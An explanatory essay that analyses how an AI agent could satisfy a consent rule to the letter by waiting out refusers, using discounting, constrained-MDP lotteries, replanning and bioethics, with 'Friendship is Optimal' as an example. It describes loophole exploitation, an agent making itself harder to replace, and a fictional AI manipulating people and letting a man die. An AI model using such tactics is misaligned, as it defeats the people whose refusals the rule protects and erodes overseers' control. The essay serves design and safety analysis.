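# Satisfying a consent constraint by waiting out the people who refuse

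## How an AI can keep a consent rule by waiting

A consent constraint forbids an agent from taking a certain action unless specified people have agreed to it. Such rules are common in human life. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement before operating, and European data protection law lets people who consented to a company's use of their data withdraw that consent at any time. Researchers have begun to write similar rules for AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

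A consent rule is most naturally written to cover the people who are present on the day the agent acts and the answers they give then. But people change their answers, move away and die, so an agent that can wait some years may find that nobody the rule covers still refuses. It can then act without breaking the rule, even though some of the people who refused never agreed. The argument that this could happen is based on how the rules are worded and how such agents weigh the future, rather than on an incident in which an AI system did it.

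### The four parts of the rule

To specify a consent constraint, a designer has to decide which action it covers, whose consent counts, what counts as a yes, and when the agent has to check.

The action needs to be specified carefully because consent to one thing is easily stretched to cover another. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, gives the example of a resident who tells a household robot to "keep the house tidy". That robot delegates the kitchen to a second robot, which arranges for a third to dispose of expired items, though nobody has asked the resident about disposing of anything. Haklidir proposes storing each consent as a record with six entries: the person, the types of action they authorise, the place, the period of validity, any exclusions, and whether the robot may pass the permission on.

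A consent rule's reference population is the people whose consent it counts. In *The Axiom of Consent*, Farzulla (2026) assigns each person a stake, which is a number for how much the decision affects them, and the affected set is everyone whose stake is above zero. The decision is authorised if the people who consent hold at least a fraction θ of the set's total stake. Setting θ to 1 requires unanimity; lower values give majority and supermajority rules, which Farzulla treats as relaxations of the principle. A person outside the set has no consent to withhold, so "boundary errors can become authorization errors". *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about bystanders, who are affected by an agent's actions without ever having dealt with it. Membership of the affected set can also change over time, so a person in it this year may be outside it in ten years.

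What counts as a yes is hard to define. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes ordinary consent as consent for a particular purpose, with a reasonable understanding of what may follow and the possibility of withdrawal. Software needs a cruder definition. In Farzulla's formula each person's consent is a 1 or a 0, and Farzulla points out that the 1 may stand for enthusiasm, reluctant acceptance, or a choice among unacceptable options. An agent that only needs the 1 has no reason to distinguish between these cases.

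*Right-to-Act* (2026) sets out a protocol in which software tests each decision against a list of conditions before the AI system carries it out. Each condition returns 1 if it holds and 0 if it fails. Such a test applies to the current decision, so a proposal that has failed fifty times will pass on the fifty-first attempt if the conditions hold that day, unless someone has written a condition about earlier failures.

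Work on consent for AI does address time, but it focuses more on how a yes can become outdated than on refusals. Haklidir notes that a patient who consented earlier may withdraw when circumstances change, and proposes that robots ask again before any irreversible action. Haklidir's record includes an end date for a permission, but it records refusals only as exclusions within a permission that somebody has granted. A person who refuses outright therefore has no record, just like a person who does not exist.

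### When "everyone agrees" becomes true

The strictest rule, "every current resident has agreed", is a universal statement in logic. It imposes one condition for each resident, so a single refusal makes it false. If only one resident refuses, the rule becomes true when that person either agrees or stops being a resident. Removing a resident never makes the rule harder to satisfy, because it only removes a condition.

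If an AI keeps waiting until nobody is left to ask, it satisfies the letter of the consent rule, because "everyone has consented" is trivially true of an empty population. Logicians call this vacuous truth. In the same way, "Every resident over the age of 150 has agreed to the reservoir" is true of every town on Earth, because no town has a resident that old.

This is easy to miss even in careful formal work. Farzulla's rule authorises a decision when the summed stakes of those who consent are at least θ times the summed stakes of everyone affected. If nobody is affected, both sums are zero, so the decision is authorised. Farzulla does not draw this consequence, and assumes that the affected set is nonempty only in the next definition, which divides by the total stake. In an empty town, a program that calculated the *share* of consenters by division would stop with an error, while one that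 compared the two sums would give permission to build.

### A town of 1,000 and a reservoir

In a hypothetical example, an AI runs a town of 1,000 adults. Its objective assigns 100 units to building a reservoir in a nearby valley, regardless of who is there to drink from it. The AI could instead use the valley for a smaller project worth 40 units, which needs nobody's consent. The valley has room for only one project, so building the smaller one would permanently rule out the reservoir.

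Of the 1,000 residents, 800 agree to the reservoir and 200 refuse. Rule A forbids the reservoir unless every current resident consents. Rule B forbids it unless at least 90% of current residents consent. Only 80% consent, so both rules forbid it today.

The example includes the smaller project so that the AI gives something up by waiting. Every year it holds out for the reservoir, it goes without the 40 units it could have had at once. Without the smaller project, the AI would lose nothing by leaving the valley empty for a century on the chance that the refusals go away.

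An agent facing this choice might have been trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in total. The agent learns a policy, which assigns an action to each situation. Doing nothing counts as an action, so "leave the valley empty while the check fails, and build when it passes" is an ordinary policy. An agent can arrive at it without being instructed to outlast anyone and without any ill will towards the 200.

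Whether waiting beats taking the 40 units depends on how much the agent discounts future rewards. The agent multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step until the reward arrives. With γ at 0.9 a year, the reservoir's 100 units count as 90 if they arrive next year and 81 if they arrive the year after. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient, while one with a low γ takes the smaller project and gives up the reservoir.

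The wait also depends on how much the town has to change before a rule lets the AI build. The table shows how many people are involved, assuming the original 800 all stay and keep agreeing.

| Change in the town | Needed under Rule A | Needed under Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusers stay and switch to yes | 200 | 100 |
| Refusers die or leave, and nobody replaces them | 200 | 112 |
| Refusers die or leave, and people who agree replace them one for one | 200 | 100 |
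| People who agree move in, and every refuser stays | impossible | 1,000 |

The 112 is larger than 100 because a refuser's departure shrinks the total without adding anyone to the yes side, so refusers must keep leaving until 800 is more than nine tenths of those who remain. The weakness in the last row applies only to Rule B, where enough newcomers who agree can meet the threshold while all 200 still refuse. Under Rule A, newcomers who agree can't outweigh the refusers, and a single newcomer who says no can block the reservoir again.

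### Attrition, replacement and a shrinking penalty

Attrition is the loss of refusals because living refusers give in, stop answering or leave. The 200 may sign because they are tired of the meetings or want the letters to stop, even if they still dislike the reservoir. Under Rules A and B, a resident who stops answering has not consented, so the AI gains from silence only if the designer has treated it as agreement or has counted only the people who reply. Farzulla warns against reading too much into an absence of resistance, because opposition may have become harder to express or people may have no way out.

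Generational replacement is a change in a population's views that happens when people die or leave and others with different views take their place. No individual has to change their mind. It is likely to be slow, and it works only if the newcomers are friendlier to the reservoir than the people they replace. The two routes overlap when a refuser sells to a buyer who likes the plan and moves in.

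An agent may also be able to delay until the penalty for overriding people no longer deters it, even if all 200 are still in the town and still refusing. This works only if the designer has turned the rule into a quantity, and even then it depends on how the designer did so. Suppose building over refusals incurs a penalty of 150 units, which is subtracted from the AI's reward and discounted at the same rate. Waiting then gains the AI nothing, because the reservoir is a net loss of 50 units today and would still be a net loss after discounting.

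Suppose instead that the designer caps the AI's total discounted cost at 5, and that overriding the refusers costs 10. With γ at 0.9 a year, building seven years from now has a discounted cost of 4.8, which is under the cap. The reservoir's discounted value is then 48 units, still more than the smaller project's 40. The numbers are made up, and the result is sensitive to them. With a cap of 3, the AI would have to plan on waiting twelve years, which would reduce the reservoir's discounted value to 28 units, and it would choose the smaller project.

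A rule that works as a gate prevents this last manoeuvre. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes an agent whose constraints are hard limits, separate from its preferences. A "consent gate" that learning does not alter helps to enforce these limits, which change only with explicit approval. The agent then has no penalty to discount. But such a gate does not by itself stop attrition or replacement, because it opens when the required people have said yes, and somebody still has to decide whether the required people include those who said no and then died.

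### The last holdout in "Friendship is Optimal"

The best-known depiction of an AI bound by a consent rule may be "Friendship is Optimal", a piece of fan fiction based on the cartoon *My Little Pony* that a writer using the name Iceman published in late 2012. According to the plot summary on the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, a games company builds an AI to run an online game and gives it one goal, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". The AI works out how to upload human minds into the game permanently, which destroys the body. It needs a person's consent to upload them, and it may not coerce anyone.

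Both safeguards are narrow. Consent does not have to be informed, and saying the right words is enough. The AI plies one character with drink to make him easier to persuade, and it arranges events so that people come to want what it offers, which its programming does not define as coercion. Readers on TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal* page add that it keeps asking no matter how often a person says no, that a yes blurted out in anger counts, and that it lets one man die when it could have given him medical help.

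Deaths also reduce the number of people who refuse. According to TV Tropes' *Friendship Is Optimal* page, about 55,000 people remain outside the game in *Always Say No*, a spin-off by a different writer, Defoloce. The AI predicts that uploads and deaths will reduce this to about 50,000 by the end of the year. It openly tells the hero what it needs from them: "For my purposes, intent and consent need not be congruent."

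In Iceman's original, the AI never persuades the last man on Earth to upload. Shortly after he dies, it starts to consume the planet to build more computing hardware. Strictly speaking, it has kept its promise to him, since it never uploaded him against his will. His death leaves no human outside the game for a rule about humans to protect. TV Tropes reports the order of events but doesn't say that a particular rule had held the AI back until then, so calling this a case of the empty population is an interpretation. That interpretation fits the wiki's remark that the AI's creator failed to consider this outcome when she set the limits on its behaviour.

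A story can serve as a counterexample here. If the plot is coherent, an AI can obey a rule to the letter and the story can still end in a way the rule's author would have hated, and one such case shows that the wording is not safe. The story is not evidence of how likely such an ending is, because Iceman chose how persuasive the AI would be and how many people would hold out, and gave the AI an unlimited lifespan. The plot also doesn't settle whether anybody was wronged. The essay *MLP* reports that readers split about evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a particularly horrifying dystopia.

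## What consent protects and whether waiting violates it

The AI in Iceman's story never uploads the last man on Earth against his will, so if it wronged him, it did so without breaking its promise. Whether it wronged him depends on what his refusal was supposed to protect. Bioethics has the most developed account of this, because philosophers, doctors and lawyers have argued since the 1970s over what makes consent valid. They usually worry about whether a patient in front of them has really consented, so applying their theories to a clear refusal from thirty years ago takes some extrapolation.

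### What makes a yes valid

Writers on informed consent usually divide it into five elements. The person receives the relevant information (disclosure), grasps it (understanding), decides free of others' control (voluntariness), is able to make this kind of decision (competence), and then consents. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, think this list describes what institutions require but is a poor definition of informed consent. For example, a physician who undergoes a procedure she already knows well can give informed consent without anyone disclosing anything to her.

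Their own definition has four conditions. The patient must act intentionally, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others, and must *authorise* the treatment. To authorise it, he must use his own authority to permit it, so a patient who submits because the doctor seems to be in charge has assented but not authorised. Someone who meets the other three conditions and declines to authorise has given an informed refusal, which can be as considered as a consent.

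Faden and Beauchamp separate this kind of consent from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. In one example, a nineteen-year-old donates a kidney to her twin after long thought, in a state where patients under 21 cannot consent to surgery. She has authorised the operation, but the hospital has no legally effective consent. Conversely, they cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not.

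An AI's consent constraint can only check for the rule-satisfying kind of consent, because a program has to look something up, but a designer can try to make the rule match real authorisation. The table applies the conditions to the ways a refusal can stop blocking the reservoir in the town of 1,000. The verdicts are inferences, since Faden and Beauchamp were not writing about agents that wait.

| How the refusal stops blocking the AI | Disclosure and understanding | Voluntariness | Competence | Authorisation |
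|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refuser gives in and signs | Can hold | Doubtful if the AI applied the pressure | Can hold | Fails if the refuser merely submitted |
| The refuser stops answering, and the AI counts silence as a yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Fails, unless people knew that silence meant yes |
| The refuser dies or leaves, and nobody moves in | No answer to test | No answer to test | No answer to test | No answer to test |
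| The refuser dies or leaves, and a newcomer says yes | Can hold | Can hold | Can hold | Can hold, for the newcomer |
| The penalty for overriding the refuser shrinks | Can hold | Can hold | Can hold | Fails, because the refuser still says no |

The competence column implies another way to satisfy the constraint. Faden and Beauchamp call competence a gatekeeping concept because it separates people whose consent one should seek from those whose consent one need not or should not seek. A refuser who develops dementia can move from the first group to the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the decision then typically passes to the patient's advance directive or to a proxy. If the town followed that practice and the refuser had left no directive, the AI could get consent from a proxy, such as the refuser's son, while the refuser still lived in the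 valley.

The newcomer's row matters most. Suppose the last of the 200 refusers dies in year 40, and her house goes to a man who has read the plans, walked the valley, heard the objections and wants the reservoir. He is competent, signs without pressure, and means to authorise the project. His consent is fully valid, because none of the conditions depends on what anyone else said earlier. The refusals delayed the reservoir by forty years, but if the refusers wanted the valley never to flood, they failed.

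Even Faden and Beauchamp's test for comparing sets of consent rules would not detect this. Other things being equal, they prefer the rules that produce more genuine authorisations, reject fewer genuine ones and accept fewer false ones. By year 40, a rule requiring every current resident's agreement does very well on all three counts, because every consent on file is genuine. Informed refusals that have stopped mattering do not affect the score, because the test counts consents.

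### Consent as the waiver of a claim

Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, give a rival account in which consent is a communication by which a person sets aside specific obligations, prohibitions or rights in a controlled way. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, describes the view behind this account. People have by default rights that protect their bodies, property and lives, and consent lifts part of that protection for a particular purpose. A surgeon's cut, for example, would be battery if the patient had not consented to the operation.

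On this account, consent matters because it removes a claim, and a person can normally waive only their own claims. When the newcomer signs, he waives his claim against the reservoir. However good his consent is, it doesn't affect the claim of the woman who owned the house before him. Either her claim ended with her death and there is nothing left to waive, or it survived her and his signature can't remove it.

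So the waiver account changes the question from whether the newcomer's consent is good enough to how long a refuser's claim lasts. A theory of waivers can't settle that alone, because it depends on a prior account of who has which claims.

Claims that outlive their holders also raise a practical difficulty. *Advance research directives* describes consent as a declaration that changes the position of third parties too, so that once one person has consented to another's act, a bystander has neither a duty nor a right to stop it. A dead woman's claim, by contrast, could survive only if someone living still had a duty to act on her refusal.

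### The case that waiting is innocent

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers understand coercion as involving a threat that a person who refuses will end up much worse off than they are now, or than they ought to be. An AI that leaves the valley alone threatens nobody, because each refuser keeps what they had when they refused. A woman of eighty who refuses because she walks in the valley every morning gets everything she asked for if she is still walking there when she dies at ninety.

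People also change their minds, and medical ethics gives priority to the latest answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the requirement, a doctor may not go ahead against a competent patient's present refusal even if she had repeatedly consented before. If a new no cancels an old yes, it is hard to see why a new yes from the same person should not cancel an old no. A rule that forbade the AI ever to ask again would hold refusers to the first answer they gave, which is a strange way to respect them. (Asking so often that people sign to make it stop is another matter.)

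Another objection, made by the British bioethicists John Harris and Antonia Cronin in the debate over organ donation, is that the dead should not rule the living. According to BioEdge's *Ignore wishes of dead if their organs are needed, say British bioethicists*, they call it absurd for dead people's wishes to restrict the use of organs that could save lives. The law protects autonomy for the sake of people's capacity to make choices, which the dead no longer have. By the same reasoning, 200 people who are long dead should not decide whether a town can have water.

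This is a good argument, but it supports the AI's case less than it first appears to. Harris and Cronin argue from a severe shortage in which identifiable patients need the organs, whereas the AI in the example wants the reservoir whether or not anybody needs the water. If living residents want the water, their interests count against the wishes of the dead. But if only the AI wants the reservoir, those wishes don't override any living person's interests, so the argument doesn't apply.

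Perhaps the most persuasive defence of waiting is that people often do it to one another. A developer who wants a corner plot, and whose elderly owner won't sell, may wait and make an offer to the heirs. Many people would find that a little cold, but few would say the developer wronged the owner. The comparison is limited, though, because the developer is ageing too and has a fair chance of dying first or losing interest. Companies and governments are already less constrained in this way, and an AI could be entirely free of the constraint.

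### The case that waiting is wrong

Even if the AI never influences anybody, a town that opposes the reservoir in nearly every generation could still end up with one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation of residents decides independently and has a 20% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one of the first ten generations agrees is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If each generation has only a 5% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one has agreed passes one half at the fourteenth generation.

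A veto that always expires is only a right to postpone, because the AI can ask again after a refusal but consent settles the question for good. The refusers have to block the project every time, while the AI needs consent only once. Residents who agree to have their valley flooded can't undo the flooding by withdrawing consent later. *Can AI be Consentful?* makes a related point about personal data, which a company can hardly remove from a trained model after the person withdraws consent.

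This seems true of any irreversible decision, including those that elected governments make. But human proposals usually have sponsors who retire, lose elections or run out of money, whereas the AI can keep the plan ready indefinitely and act on the first day the check passes. In a town where support drifts up and down, a 90% threshold means it will build on a day when support is unusually high. It can do this without changing anyone's mind, because it controls the date of the count.

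In *Consent across power differentials* (2024), a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, Ramana Kumar asks how anyone can respect the wishes of a person over whom they have a great deal of control. The stronger party can manipulate, even inadvertently, whatever sign they use to check that the person agrees. A babysitter may know from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in different settings. By choosing the setting, she largely chooses the child's answer, however much she loves the child.

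Kumar deliberately sets bad intentions aside, and the remaining problem fits the waiting AI well. Kumar lists intelligence as a form of power, including the ability to strategise "over longer time horizons" than the other party. Such patience is therefore a form of power even if the agent does nothing else with it. Kumar also thinks that a single round of asking and agreeing is too simple a model, because respect involves leaving people room to change their minds and to notice things they could not have anticipated. An agent that stops listening once the residents say yes leaves them no such room.

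In this informal post, Kumar does not claim to have a solution. Kumar suggests that the only real solution may be to reduce the difference in power and make decisions jointly, but doubts that anyone could remove the difference completely.

A commenter on Kumar's post adds that power in one domain can carry over into another, as when a boss has a relationship with an employee. This is a serious problem for the town's AI if it also allocates housing or runs the clinic. When doctors ask their own patients to join a study, a patient may fear that refusing will affect their care. Many people think this fear can make the consent involuntary, even if the doctor never meant to cause it. Every resident of the town is in the same position as those patients.

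Another commenter objects that consent assumes a person is the best judge of their own good, which may not be true compared with a superintelligence that is on their side. The commenter thinks such an AI should sometimes act first, as a babysitter distracts a baby before it reaches something dangerous. Someone replying in the thread is wary of this paternalism. If the objection is correct, it is a reason to omit the consent constraint or add exceptions to it. It doesn't really defend waiting once a designer has decided that the residents' refusals should count.

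A milder complaint is that an agent can wait out its opponents without ever learning why they object. If it had asked, it might have discovered that a smaller dam or another valley would have satisfied them. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, criticises treating consent mainly as a gate that people open for one another, and argues for the value of shared understanding.

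It is uncertain how much a better-worded rule would help. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) survey consent across American law, from data privacy to collective bargaining. They conclude that changing the consent rules themselves typically fails to protect the weaker party, because the trouble lies in unequal power, missing information and a lack of alternatives. Their evidence concerns people and institutions, and a designer has more control over an AI's objective than a legislature has over a company's. Still, it would be surprising if careful drafting eliminated the problem Kumar describes.

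### Refusals about a body and refusals about a valley

The two sides disagree partly because they have different refusals in mind. If a patient refuses chemotherapy, the refusal protects her body and what remains of her life. Once she has died, no doctor can give her the treatment she refused. But the reservoir would change the land for everybody who came later, and some of those who refused it may have done so for those people's sake. The same is true of abolishing a town council or releasing a new species into a river. Successors have a stake in these changes and may want or dread them.

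Organ donation shows that personal refusals, and not only shared ones, can still bind others after death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation of Human Organs* reports that in nearly all countries with a transplant programme, doctors will not take organs from a dead person who is known to have refused, even if the family wants to donate. Under the Texas Health and Safety Code (2009), a refusal that the person never revoked bars everyone else from donating that person's body or organs, with limited exceptions and unless the refusal itself provides otherwise. The Hawaii Revised Statutes use nearly the same words.

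The family is in a position much like that of the newcomer in the valley. A daughter may sincerely authorise the donation, with full understanding and under no pressure, but her consent has no effect because the person whose body it is had already refused. Ordinary medical practice therefore already recognises a kind of refusal that still holds after the person who made it has died.

It also distinguishes a person who refused from one who never answered. Virtually no country requires the dead person to have agreed beforehand. If they left no refusal, the family's agreement is enough, and in some places the family only has to not object. Haklidir's permission records for robots do not make this distinction.

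Philosophers disagree about why a dead person's refusal should count. Some think people have interests that survive them, so taking the organ harms the person who refused. Others think only the fears of the living matter, and that people would live less happily if they knew doctors would ignore their refusals. Even the more modest second view gives some reason against the AI's waiting, because residents who know it will build once they are gone have to live with that knowledge. Harris and others reply that such interests weigh very little against the needs of patients with failing organs. Some philosophers would have the state take organs regardless of refusals, but that proposal has had little political support.

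The practice suggests distinguishing refusals by whether the refused act can still happen after the refuser's death and who else has a claim on the thing, rather than by whether they concern bodies or land. On the usual view, nobody acquires a claim to a dead man's kidneys that could compete with his refusal, so it can stand unchanged. Respecting it also burdens the living only briefly, since organs soon become unusable. Later residents of the valley do acquire claims to it, by living there and depending on it. An old refusal about the valley may still deserve weight, but their claims have to count too, and the burden of honouring the refusal can grow for centuries.

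The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, calls on states to seek a people's free, prior and informed consent, through its own representative institutions, before approving projects that affect its lands. It also recognises responsibilities to future generations in connection with the land. Because the consent belongs to the people as a whole, a refusal need not lapse when the elders who decided on it die, much as a treaty doesn't lapse when its signatories die. An AI therefore couldn't establish a people's consent merely by polling the individuals alive on a given day.

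After a collective refusal, a government or an AI could still wait until a friendlier council replaces the one that refused. A people can change its answer, and its younger members have every right to take part in changing it. "Free" is usually understood to rule out coercion and manipulation, and "prior" to mean that the question comes before the project is under way, so the standard limits how the stronger party may behave while it waits, but not how long it may wait. Governments and lawyers also dispute whether the standard gives a people a veto or only a right to a serious attempt at agreement.

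### Three questions for judging a case

The arguments on both sides depend on whether the agent caused the refusals to disappear, whether the wait harmed the refusers, and whether their claim outlasted them. If any of these is true, somebody has a complaint. If none is, the agent has probably done nothing worse than the developer with the corner plot.

Causation is easy to judge when the AI badgers people until they sign, or lets a refuser die when it could have given him medical help, as in Iceman's story. It is much harder to judge when the AI runs the town, because its decisions about buses, rents and schools affect who stays and what their children come to want, whether or not it has the reservoir in mind. A reasonable test is whether the same people would have left, and the same people would have changed their minds, if the AI had run the town equally well but had no interest in the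 reservoir. If so, the AI did not remove their refusals. This would be difficult to find out, because the AI probably holds most of the records.

An empty valley does no harm to a person who wants it empty, but a permanent threat to flood it can do a good deal. Farmers may be unable to sell land that everybody expects to be under water one day. The town may also go without the smaller project because the AI is saving the site. If that project would have given the residents cleaner water, the AI's waiting has left them worse off, and the refusers are suffering harm because they refused.

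Whether a person's claim against a project survives her death depends on what she refused and why. A resident who objected to a dam because of ten years of construction noise has no complaint if it is built after she dies. Her neighbour objected because her parents are buried in the valley and she expects to be buried beside them. An AI that waited for the neighbour to die, harming nobody in the meantime, could still wrong her by flooding the graves the year after her funeral.

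## How discounting decides whether waiting pays

With a yearly discount factor of γ, the AI in the hypothetical town does better to wait T years for the reservoir's 100 units than to take the smaller project's 40 units now if

γ^T × 100 > 40.

Suppose it would take 55 years for every refuser to die or leave. The break-even γ is then the 55th root of 0.4, or about 0.983. An agent with a γ of 0.99 values the distant reservoir at 57.5 units, so it waits. With a γ of 0.98, the value falls to 32.9 units, so the agent builds the smaller project this year. In this example, a difference in γ that a designer might consider negligible determines whether the valley is flooded.

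### Horizons, steps and averages

Researchers often describe an agent's patience by its effective horizon, which is 1/(1 − γ). This is the value the agent places on receiving one unit of reward every year forever, since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). With a γ of 0.99, that endless stream is worth as much as 100 years of undiscounted rewards.

| Yearly γ | Effective horizon | Value today of a reservoir in 55 years | Longest wait that pays |
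|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 years | 0.3 | 8.7 years |
| 0.95 | 20 years | 6.0 | 17.9 years |
| 0.98 | 50 years | 32.9 | 45.4 years |
| 0.99 | 100 years | 57.5 | 91.2 years |
| 0.999 | 1,000 years | 94.6 | 916 years |

A reward one full horizon away still keeps about 37% of its value, so an agent will wait somewhat longer for a bigger prize. The reservoir is worth 2.5 times as much as the smaller project, so the agent will wait at most about 0.9 horizons for it. If the reservoir were worth ten times its current value, the agent would wait up to about 3.2 horizons. Patience therefore matters more than the size of the prize, because doubling the horizon doubles the acceptable wait, while doubling the prize adds only about 0.7 horizons.

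None of this means anything in years until somebody says how long a step lasts. A γ of 0.99 is a common setting in reinforcement learning, and it gives a horizon of 100 steps. If the town's AI acts once a year, that is a century. If it acts once a day, it is a little over three months, and the yearly factor is 0.99 multiplied by itself 365 times, which is about 0.026. Such an AI would value the reservoir in 55 years at practically nothing. To make the 55-year wait worthwhile, a daily agent needs a γ above about 0.99995, and an agent that acts every second needs one that falls short of 1 by only five parts in ten billion. (Ordinary single-precision arithmetic would round that figure to exactly 1, and the agent would stop discounting altogether.)

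Some designers avoid discounting by telling the agent to maximise its average reward per step. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (Gattami, 2019) defines this as the limit of the expected total reward divided by the number of steps, as the number of steps grows without bound. A single payment of 100 would not change this average, so suppose instead that the reservoir pays 100 units every year for ever and the smaller project pays 40. An average-reward agent would then wait 55 years for the reservoir, or 55,000, because no finite run of empty years changes the average. For the same reason, it gains nothing by hurrying once the town agrees.

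### Agents that change their minds about waiting

The discounting so far is exponential, with the same factor for every year of delay. Human choices usually fit a hyperbolic curve better. On that curve, a reward A after a delay D is worth A/(1 + kD), and a larger k means less patience. The value falls steeply at first and then flattens, so a person may mind a delay from today to next year far more than a delay from year 30 to year 31.

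Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent reverse its own plans. Suppose the town's AI has a k of 0.05 a year, the smaller project cannot start until year 20, and the reservoir becomes permissible in year 55. Today the AI values the smaller project at 20 units and the reservoir at 26.7, so it plans to wait for the reservoir. In year 20, the smaller project is worth its full 40 units and the reservoir, still 35 years off, is worth 36.4. The AI now builds the smaller project, although nothing unexpected has happened. An agent that discounts exponentially would have kept to its plan, because its values for both projects would have risen by the same factor over the 20 years.

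So if an overseer asks a hyperbolic agent whether it intends to outlast the refusers, the agent may give an honest answer that turns out to be wrong. The error can be reassuring, as it is here, where the agent intends to wait for the reservoir but later settles for the smaller project. But an agent that foresaw this switch might prevent it, for example by making the smaller project impossible while it still preferred the reservoir.

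### Why a patient agent might hurry

Even an agent that does not discount has reasons not to wait. A rival may build houses in the valley, the town may shut the AI down, or the river may dry up. If the opportunity has a probability h of disappearing each year, the reservoir's expected value is multiplied by 1 − h for each year of waiting, just as if the agent discounted it. An agent that does not discount but expects a 2% risk each year therefore behaves like one with a γ of 0.98 and takes the smaller project. For an agent with a γ of 0.99, a yearly risk above about 0.7% makes the 55-year wait worse than taking the smaller project.

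This is somewhat reassuring, since few human institutions can count on a 99.3% chance of surviving each year for half a century with their plans intact. It is less reassuring if the AI wants the reservoir to exist, whoever builds it, because such an AI loses little by being shut down if it expects its successor to want the same thing. The risk also gives a patient agent a reason to make itself harder to replace. With a γ of 0.99 and a 1% yearly risk, the reservoir is worth 33.1 units and waiting is not worthwhile. If the agent can halve the risk by making itself harder to replace, the reservoir is worth 43.7 units and waiting becomes worthwhile again.

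Uncertainty about the date, by contrast, can make an agent more willing to wait. Suppose the refusers will be gone in either 10 years or 100, with equal probability. The average wait is 55 years, and an agent with a γ of 0.98 would reject a certain wait of that length. But the two possibilities are worth 81.7 and 13.3 units, so the gamble is worth 47.5 and the agent waits. If the refusers are still there in year 10, the agent can do better by giving up and building the smaller project, which raises the value of the plan to 57.2. The option to stop may therefore lead an agent to start waiting even if it would reject a certain 55-year wait, and a designer who calculates only the average delay will underestimate how often this happens.

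### When the limit itself is discounted

Discounting can also weaken the constraint itself, as the earlier example of a capped penalty showed. That example was a simple constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent must find the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the expected discounted total of a separate penalty, calculated from the start, below a limit.

To isolate the effect of discounting, suppose nobody in the town ever dies, leaves or changes their mind. Building over refusals has a cost of 1, the limit on discounted cost is 0.1, and the cost shrinks by a factor of 0.95 a year. Building in year T then has a discounted cost of 0.95^T, which first drops below 0.1 in year 45. The policy "leave the valley empty for 45 years, then build" therefore satisfies the constraint, even though all 200 refusers are still there and object. If the reward shrinks by a factor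 of only 0.99 a year, building the reservoir in year 45 is worth 63.6 units, well above the value of the smaller project.

Waiting is worthwhile here because the cost shrinks much faster than the reward. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) applies a single discount factor to the objective and every constraint, which is the more standard arrangement. If both factors in the town were 0.99, the first permissible year would move to 230. The reservoir would then be worth 9.9 units, so the AI would prefer the smaller project. No other shared factor would make waiting worthwhile, because by the time the cost had shrunk to a tenth of its original size, the reward would have too. Waiting was still worthwhile with a shared factor in the earlier example because the cap was half the cost, so the reservoir could keep almost half its value.

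A shared factor still doesn't make the limit safe, because the limit applies to an *expected* cost. The AI can draw lots today, building the reservoir with a probability of 10% and the smaller project otherwise. The expected cost is 0.1, which the constraint permits, and the expected reward is 46 units instead of 40. If the refusers will be gone by year 55, the AI can do better still by waiting, instead of building the smaller project, when the draw goes against the reservoir. That plan is worth 61.8 units. Such lotteries are a normal part of the theory. Chen and colleagues define a "mixing policy" as one that picks a policy at random before the first step and follows it from then on.

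The problem gets worse if the AI makes a new plan every January and treats that day as the start. It then has a new 10% allowance each year, so even though each year's plan satisfies its own constraint, the chance that the AI has built despite the refusals reaches 52% after seven years.

Chen and colleagues also multiply every discounted total by 1 − γ, which turns it into a weighted average per step. This is convenient for the problems they study, such as stock control and queues, where costs recur, but it suits a one-off, irreversible act less well. With a γ of 0.95, a cost of 1 today counts as only 0.05 on their scale, so a designer who copied the limit of 0.1 without rescaling it would have permitted the reservoir on the first day.

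Setting the limit to zero would rule out both waiting and lotteries, because 0.95^T never reaches zero, and neither does the expected cost of a lottery with any chance of building. But an agent can rarely be certain that it has everyone's consent. If it is 99.9% sure that the last signature is genuine, the expected cost of building is 0.001, and a zero limit forbids the reservoir even in a town that wants it. Designers therefore have a good reason to set the limit above zero, but the agent can then meet any such limit without consent by waiting long enough to build or by using a lottery with a small enough chance of building.

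### Limits at every step and after every history

Gattami studies peak constraints, which have to hold at every step rather than in total. Each one is a condition on the agent's current state and action, so it determines which actions are permitted in each state. Discounting can't loosen such a condition. As Gattami notes, multiplying it by a positive discount factor gives an equivalent condition, because the sign doesn't change. If the condition forbids building while someone refuses, it applies equally in year 45 and year 230.

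Gattami's learning method suits the town less well than the constraint does. The agent starts without knowing the conditions and learns them from samples, so it inevitably violates some of them along the way. An AI cannot reasonably learn that flooding a valley is forbidden by flooding it. For discounted rewards, the convergence result also assumes that every state stays reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible acts. A designer would have to write the list of permitted actions by hand.

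Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, keep the discounted total but check it more often. They object that a limit calculated only at the start lets low early costs offset high later ones, and good histories offset bad ones. A robot that is safe on average over its whole deployment may still be dangerous once it has entered a narrow passage full of people. They therefore recalculate the expected future cost after every history the agent could reach, restarting the discounting each time, and require the result to stay under a limit set for the current state.

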